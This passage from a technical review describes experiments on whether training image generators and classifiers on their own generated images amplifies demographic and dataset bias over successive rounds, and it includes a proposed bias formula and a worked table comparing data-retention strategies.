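Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a more realistic loop that kept the original images and added generated ones, discarding the oldest generated images when the collection grew too large. They also removed images that people easily recognised as fake or that CLIP and the previous classifier scored poorly. In each round they trained a new generator and several image classifiers. The groups were colours of digits and kinds of objects, not groups of people.

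The results depended on the dataset and the classifier:

- **Coloured digits.** Over ten rounds, accuracy and the main fairness scores mostly improved slightly, whether or not the colours were balanced at the start. The accuracy for the worst-served groups rose in some classifiers and fell in others.
- **Small photographs of objects.** Over ten rounds, accuracy often fell. Gaps between groups narrowed on two measures when the classifiers learned from scratch, but more of the classifiers that had already trained on ImageNet became less fair.
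- **Objects with misleading backgrounds.** Over four rounds with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifiers relied less on the background, although the accuracy of the larger ones declined.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that bias in each round equals the previous round's bias multiplied by

A = (1 − γ) × (1 + d + a(1 − q) + b × u)

Here γ is the classifier's ability to resist bias, d reflects the bias in the dataset, q is the quality of the generated images, and u is how much the generator overproduces common kinds of image. The constants a and b set the weights of q and u. Bias grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The researchers didn't estimate these values, so the formula lists possible causes but can't predict whether bias will grow or shrink in a new loop.

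Developers can also use generated images to reduce bias. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers trained with images from specially tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. In two of the tests, switching to heavily biased real data lowered accuracy by less than 7 points with the best of these methods and by more than 60 points with some conventional bias corrections.

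### Why the results differ

The study by Chen and colleagues is the closest of these to web contamination, but its design could have hidden compounding. It covered only one round, so errors could not build on each other. The researchers replaced images at random, without a filter or user choosing which generated images to keep. They also trained CLIP and captioning models, not another image generator, so their results bear on the tools that select and describe training images but not directly on the images a later generator would produce.

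The choice of prompts may matter most, because captions often state gender. In the comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, Stable Diffusion amplified bias by 0.68 points with training captions as prompts and by 12.57 points with short prompts. If generated images replaced 40% of a dataset, those figures would add

- 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.3 points with the original captions
- 0.4 × 12.57 = 5.0 points with short prompts

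If people post the pictures they generate from short prompts, the full skew of those pictures enters the next dataset, whatever its cause. Chen and colleagues probably underestimated this effect because they assumed that people's prompts resemble existing captions.

They offer two explanations. CC3M and COCO were already heavily skewed, so replacing their images with similarly skewed ones might change little. In COCO's test images, people with lighter skin outnumbered those with darker skin by nine to one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur faces in pictures of several people, which could have removed cues that a model uses to learn about gender or age. Newer generators draw faces better, so their images may not have this accidental benefit.

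Poor image quality may therefore have hidden bias here, but it may have exaggerated the loss of men in the chains of small generators. Neither result reliably predicts what happens in a loop where the images still look good.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The amount of real data used in training also varies between experiments. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) describes three kinds of loop that researchers study, in which each new model learns from generated data alone, from generated data added to a fixed real dataset, or from a mixture that includes fresh real data every time.

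A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a generator always adds 4 percentage points to the skew of its training data, close to the 4.35 points left in the fairest comparison by Seshadri and colleagues. If each model learns only from the last one's output, the added skew after n rounds is 4n. If developers keep all earlier data and add an equally large generated batch each time, it is

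4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The table also includes a loop in which, after the first round, half of each round's data is fresh and free of generated images:

| Round | Generated data only | All earlier data kept | Half fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 11.7 | 8.0 |

Keeping the old data greatly slows the growth but doesn't stop it in this example, because the original images are only a tenth of the total by round 10. Real generators won't add the same amount every time.

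Experiments generally support keeping real data in the training set. When Wyllie and colleagues used half real images in a chain of models trained on coloured digits, the deterioration slowed greatly. Proskurina and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues showing that enough human data can prevent or weaken the collapse of a model's output. A study by He and colleagues found that producing more synthetic data didn't prevent the collapse, but that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity. A quality filter could still favour some groups, as reward models do, so researchers also need to count how many people from each group remain after filtering.

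One result conflicts with this. According to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), Bohacek and Farid retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own pictures of faces for five rounds, and the faces became severely distorted and looked alike even when 97% of the training images were real. This suggests that a high share of real images doesn't always prevent degradation, though the finding concerns quality and variety, not the balance between groups. No published experiment appears to have compared adding generated images to real ones with replacing the real ones in a current text-to-image generator, and counted who appears in the pictures after each round.
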